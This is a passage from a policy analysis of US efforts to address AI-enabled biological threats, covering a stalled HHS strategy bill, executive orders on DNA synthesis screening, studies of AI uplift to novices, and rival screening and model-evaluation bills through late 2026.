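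Dunn and Trahan introduced the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act on 24 November 2026. Neither mentioned AI in their statements in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Trahan mentioned measles and flu, and Dunn mentioned Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Dunn also said that "preparedness requires more than a plan on paper", which is close to the main criticism of the strategy bill. It is unclear whether the renewal contains a smaller AI provision. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated eight days earlier, still described the effects of AI on biology as something Congress "may continue to assess".

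### Why did the strategy bill fail?

The public record shows fairly well why the PAHPA renewal failed: its size, the disagreement over drug shortages, the competition with government funding and the objections raised in December 2024. It shows much less about why the strategy bill did not advance. The HELP Committee took no recorded action on either version and gave no reason.

The failure of the PAHPA bill, S. 2333, does not fully explain why the strategy never became a legal requirement. Under the committee's July 2023 version, the National Academies would have studied AI and HHS would have reported on its actions, but nobody would have had to write the strategy.

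The committee's reasons can only be inferred. A study required less of HHS than a full strategy and was easier to justify on the thin evidence of mid-2023. Some senators may also have thought it premature to demand a strategy within 180 days for a danger nobody had measured. If so, the committee's choice was reasonable in 2023, but it looks worse in hindsight because the study depended on a bill that never passed.

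The strategy bill's limited support probably mattered too. It had one cosponsor in each Congress, no House companion in the second, and no endorsers in Markey's 2023 announcement. But wide support would not have guaranteed success. S. 2333 failed even though the committee's chair and senior Republican backed it and the committee approved it by 17 votes to 3.

S. 501 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, which is very unlikely. The Dunn–Trahan renewal, introduced less than six weeks before that date, faces the same deadline. To revive the strategy bill, a senator would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the HELP Committee would start over. Roll Call's *Health Care* page reported in November 2026 that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had chosen to be the committee's next ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.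 The new chair will therefore be a Democrat, who will decide which bills the committee considers, so a new version might do better with a Democrat as its lead sponsor.

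## Federal action and new evidence since 2023

While the strategy bill was in committee, two presidents issued executive orders on parts of its subject. Executive orders don't need a vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel them. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI in general, on 30 October 2023, three months after Budd introduced the bill.

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also told the Department of Defense to commission a National Academies study of AI and biological risk, similar to the one the HELP Committee wanted HHS to commission under the committee's bill to renew PAHPA. Companies building the most powerful models had to report their safety test results to the government, and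 the reporting threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biden's order also covered synthetic DNA. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs the physical genetic material, and specialised companies make DNA to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy back to 2010, when the government first published guidance for suppliers. That guidance and its 2023 revision were both voluntary.

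In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. As a condition of federal life sciences funding, scientists would have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Markey and Eshoo had proposed a similar purchasing rule in 2023. The framework did not bind suppliers directly, so a company could still skip screening if it was willing to lose those customers.

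Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That ended the reporting duty for AI companies, but the National Academies finished their study and the screening framework stayed in place for a few months. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, and told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The new version was due in August 2025. A year later it had not appeared, and in September 2026 ASPR was still promising an update on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had raised the matter in June, more than 400 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14292, in a letter to OSTP's director about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Ossoff, 2026).

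The delay is odd, because the administration says it wants stricter screening. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* lists a proposal from the administration's July 2025 plan that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers with robust screening, backed by enforcement. The plan also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for the government to assess AI models for national security risks. The administration has not issued the stronger screening rule it endorsed, even though it put the existing one in doubt.

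The May 2025 order called for replacing a 2024 policy on dual-use research and on pathogens that scientists make more likely to cause a pandemic. It led to one new policy. In July 2026, the White House issued a government-wide policy meant to stop high-risk research in the life sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Has HHS made a plan of its own?

HHS had to write a National Health Security Strategy for this period whether or not the bill passed. ASPR's *National Health Security Strategy 2023–2026* contains one sentence on AI, in a passage about weapons and biotechnology. ASPR wrote that the country must prepare for malicious use of AI and machine learning, which could enable new biological weapons that are harder to detect. None of the strategy's three goals or eleven objectives mentions AI, although one objective covers cyberattacks on health systems.

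Much of the strategy would still be useful against an AI-designed pathogen. ASPR wanted better disease surveillance, more domestic manufacturing, and medical countermeasures that it could deploy quickly against an unknown threat. But nothing in the strategy depends on AI making an attack more likely. The next edition is due in 2026. The law sets ten preparedness goals that each edition must address, and none of them mentions AI, so ASPR could again cover the subject in only one sentence.

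HHS does not appear to have published a plan for AI-enabled biological threats in 2025 or 2026. ASPR's recent public account of its AI work, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), is about hospital computers. It describes AI products as a new way for attackers to get into health systems and recommends two industry guides on managing that risk. ASPR is in effect treating AI as part of cybersecurity, the subject of the order that Budd and Markey had adapted to AI.

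The White House has cut its biosecurity staff, according to an August 2026 *Washington Post* report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. About 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House by the end of Biden's term. The new administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked exclusively on biosecurity. It also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An official told the *Washington Post* that the administration was strengthening Biden's limited policies and had been developing its own for over a year.

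There are signs of renewed interest. The Jerusalem Post mentions both a new White House initiative involving a senior HHS official and several briefings with OpenAI on biological risk. The armed forces have publicly gone further. *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026) describes an Army strategy to be able to fight and win under biological attack by 2035. Hospitals and state health departments have no equivalent document for AI-enabled threats.

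### What researchers learned about the risk

The National Academies published the study that Biden had ordered, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. The committee concluded that AI tools could help design relatively simple things, such as individual proteins, but that no available tool could design an entirely new virus. Researchers lacked the data to train such a tool, and someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. These conclusions apply to the biological design tools of early 2025, which have improved since.

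In 2023, the main open question about chatbots was whether their written advice could help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

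The trial is much better evidence than the MIT classroom exercise. It supports specialists who said in 2023 that practical skill was the main obstacle. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it provides no evidence about trained scientists who move into an unfamiliar field. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

Anthropic has judged newer models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later and stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos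 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

Other assessments in 2026 put the models' knowledge well above that of GPT-4 in 2023. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. The Foundation for American Innovation's June open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), states that AI systems outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. The letter nonetheless calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

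All of this can be true at once. A model may know more than a virologist and still be of little use to a beginner who contaminates every sample. The same model might help an experienced biologist a great deal, which a trial of novices would not show. Hong and colleagues also worked to a different standard of proof from Anthropic's. Researchers report an effect only if the difference between the groups is too large to put down to chance. A company deciding whether to add safeguards has reason to act on weaker evidence, because waiting for proof could be disastrous.

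There is now some evidence of people trying to misuse AI in biology. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, discusses five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic had disclosed, one involving a bird flu researcher. Anthropic banned the accounts. Raj Panjabi, who held the White House post under Biden, thinks the cases prove neither that biological weapons have become easy to make nor that the safeguards are good enough. An attacker would still need DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi is concerned with how far AI helped each person towards physical work, which the number of banned accounts does not show.

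### The five required contents, three years on

By December 2026 the government had produced work relevant to each item in the strategy bill, but nearly all of it either covered health emergencies in general or came from offices outside HHS.

| Required content | Closest public equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A: a preparedness framework | The National Health Security Strategy, for all emergencies | A framework for misuse of AI |
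| B: the Secretary's duties and goals, with metrics | General health security goals, and 19 preparedness capabilities for states and hospitals | Goals and metrics for AI-enabled threats |
| C: gaps in public health capabilities | General weaknesses listed by ASPR and GAO | An HHS account of which gaps AI makes more dangerous |
| D: strategies to close the gaps | Plans for staff, manufacturing and countermeasures in the National Health Security Strategy | Measures chosen because of AI |
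| E: strategies to reduce the risk itself | The AI Action Plan, the 2024 screening framework and the July 2026 research policy | A replacement for the framework, and an HHS strategy that connects these measures |

The government has done the most on item E, which looked the hardest for a health department. That makes sense, since DNA suppliers and AI companies mostly deal with agencies other than the health department. The bill's second named danger, viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, has had less attention. ASPR discusses resistance at some length, citing the 2.8 million resistant infections Americans get each year, and recommends new antibiotics and faster tests. But it treats resistance as a result of how people use antibiotics, not of someone designing a resistant strain.

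Items B and C are the weakest, and AI is only part of the reason. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) examined two HHS programmes that gave states and other jurisdictions almost $900 million in 2024 to prepare for emergencies. HHS has defined 15 capabilities that public health systems need, such as testing at scale for new pathogens, and four for health care, but it does not collect or analyse information on whether jurisdictions have them. ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which run the programmes, managed them jointly until 2018 but had no formal way to coordinate them at the time of the review. HHS accepted all five of GAO's recommendations.

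This somewhat supports the strategy bill, because a department that does not know its general gaps cannot identify which ones AI makes worse. It also suggests that HHS would have struggled to write a good strategy in 180 days.

Panjabi suggests what a useful metric under item B might look like. In 2023, after a bird flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency. The data did not show such spread, so they waited. Panjabi proposes similar triggers for AI, each tied to an action decided in advance. One is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that normally need an expert. Another is an order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous sequence that an AI system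 had generated. HHS could have put such triggers in a strategy without new powers.

### Bills that go further

Most of the newer proposals in Congress would impose regulations. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists dozens of bills on biosecurity and AI from 2023 onwards and records which ones reached a committee markup (a session to amend and approve a bill) or a floor vote. S. 501 had reached neither stage by August. The report's summary slightly overstates the bill's scope, saying that it covers the benefits of AI for public health and requires coordination with security agencies, though neither provision is in the bill's text.

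The most direct rival is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require DNA suppliers to screen all orders and customers under Department of Commerce rules, and the government would maintain a list of dangerous sequences. The bill would also give the White House 90 days to assess biosecurity oversight, clarify responsibilities, and find gaps in resources (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). This assessment resembles items B and C of the strategy bill, but it concerns oversight of biological research and technology more than hospital readiness. As of October, S. 3741 had not moved since January.

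A milder House bill, H.R. 3029, has advanced further, to a committee markup. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop screening standards but would not require anyone to screen.

Other bills target AI developers. S. 2938, from Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate the most advanced models before release, including for their ability to help with biological weapons, and would require developers to supply the necessary information. H.R. 8094 would make developers disclose their models' training data, test results and known risks. Blackburn has also drafted a broader bill that would give developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but it had not been formally introduced by August. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues record no markup for any of these bills.

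For now, the main federal arrangement with AI companies on this subject is voluntary. On 6 October 2026, Trump and the heads of several large companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord mostly leaves the companies to design the safeguards and decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

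Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed the June letter, which urged Congress to make DNA screening mandatory before the session ended. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) counted 69 signatories when the letter came out. In the letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the signatories also asked for suppliers to keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat even if someone had split it across orders that each looked harmless. The letter proposes no new duties for AI developers.

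Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, DNA companies in the industry that would be regulated, signed the letter too. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, and a legal requirement would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. The biosecurity researcher Sandbrink also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, told Fortune (2026) that the proposal was achievable and uncontroversial.

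### Controls at the source or preparedness?

The case for controls is that stopping an attack is far better than treating its victims, and that an attacker has to pass through a few points where someone can check. DNA synthesis is the best of these points. Screening affects a small industry, and it is worth having even if AI adds nothing to the danger, since scientists had worried about mail-order DNA for years before chatbots existed. It also doesn't depend on settling the argument about uplift, because a supplier does not have to know whether a chatbot helped the customer.

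A supplier that screens for known dangerous sequences may miss a new one with the same effect, which a design tool might produce. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want suppliers to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and want safeguards built into benchtop machines. American law also would not bind foreign suppliers that sell elsewhere. Rules for AI models are harder to get right. The Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow medical research, while weak regulation could permit a catastrophe. It has proposed that licensed private auditors enforce safeguards in advanced models.

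Better surveillance, faster tests and spare manufacturing capacity help in any outbreak, whatever its source. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want controls on models and DNA, but most of their chapters cover detection, response and recovery because they expect prevention to fail sometimes. They recommend a dedicated biosecurity team within HHS. OpenAI accepts part of the case for preparedness in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, which describes effective biological resilience as dependent on public health institutions, laboratories and manufacturing as well as technology.

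Preparedness is expensive, and its benefits are hard to see in a year without an emergency. A plan costs almost nothing, so it is tempting for Congress to pass the plan and skip the rest. Mandatory screening probably deserves Congress's time more, since the suppliers want it and the bill already exists. But screening would not make HHS any better prepared for an attack that it failed to prevent.

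The Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363), from Virginia Democrat Tim Kaine, may be the nearest successor to Budd and Markey's idea among the 2026 bills. It would require federal agencies to analyse the risks of engineered biology, including accidental releases, and identify gaps in the country's preparedness. Unlike the strategy bill, it would also require them to recommend changes to the law and say how much money they need.
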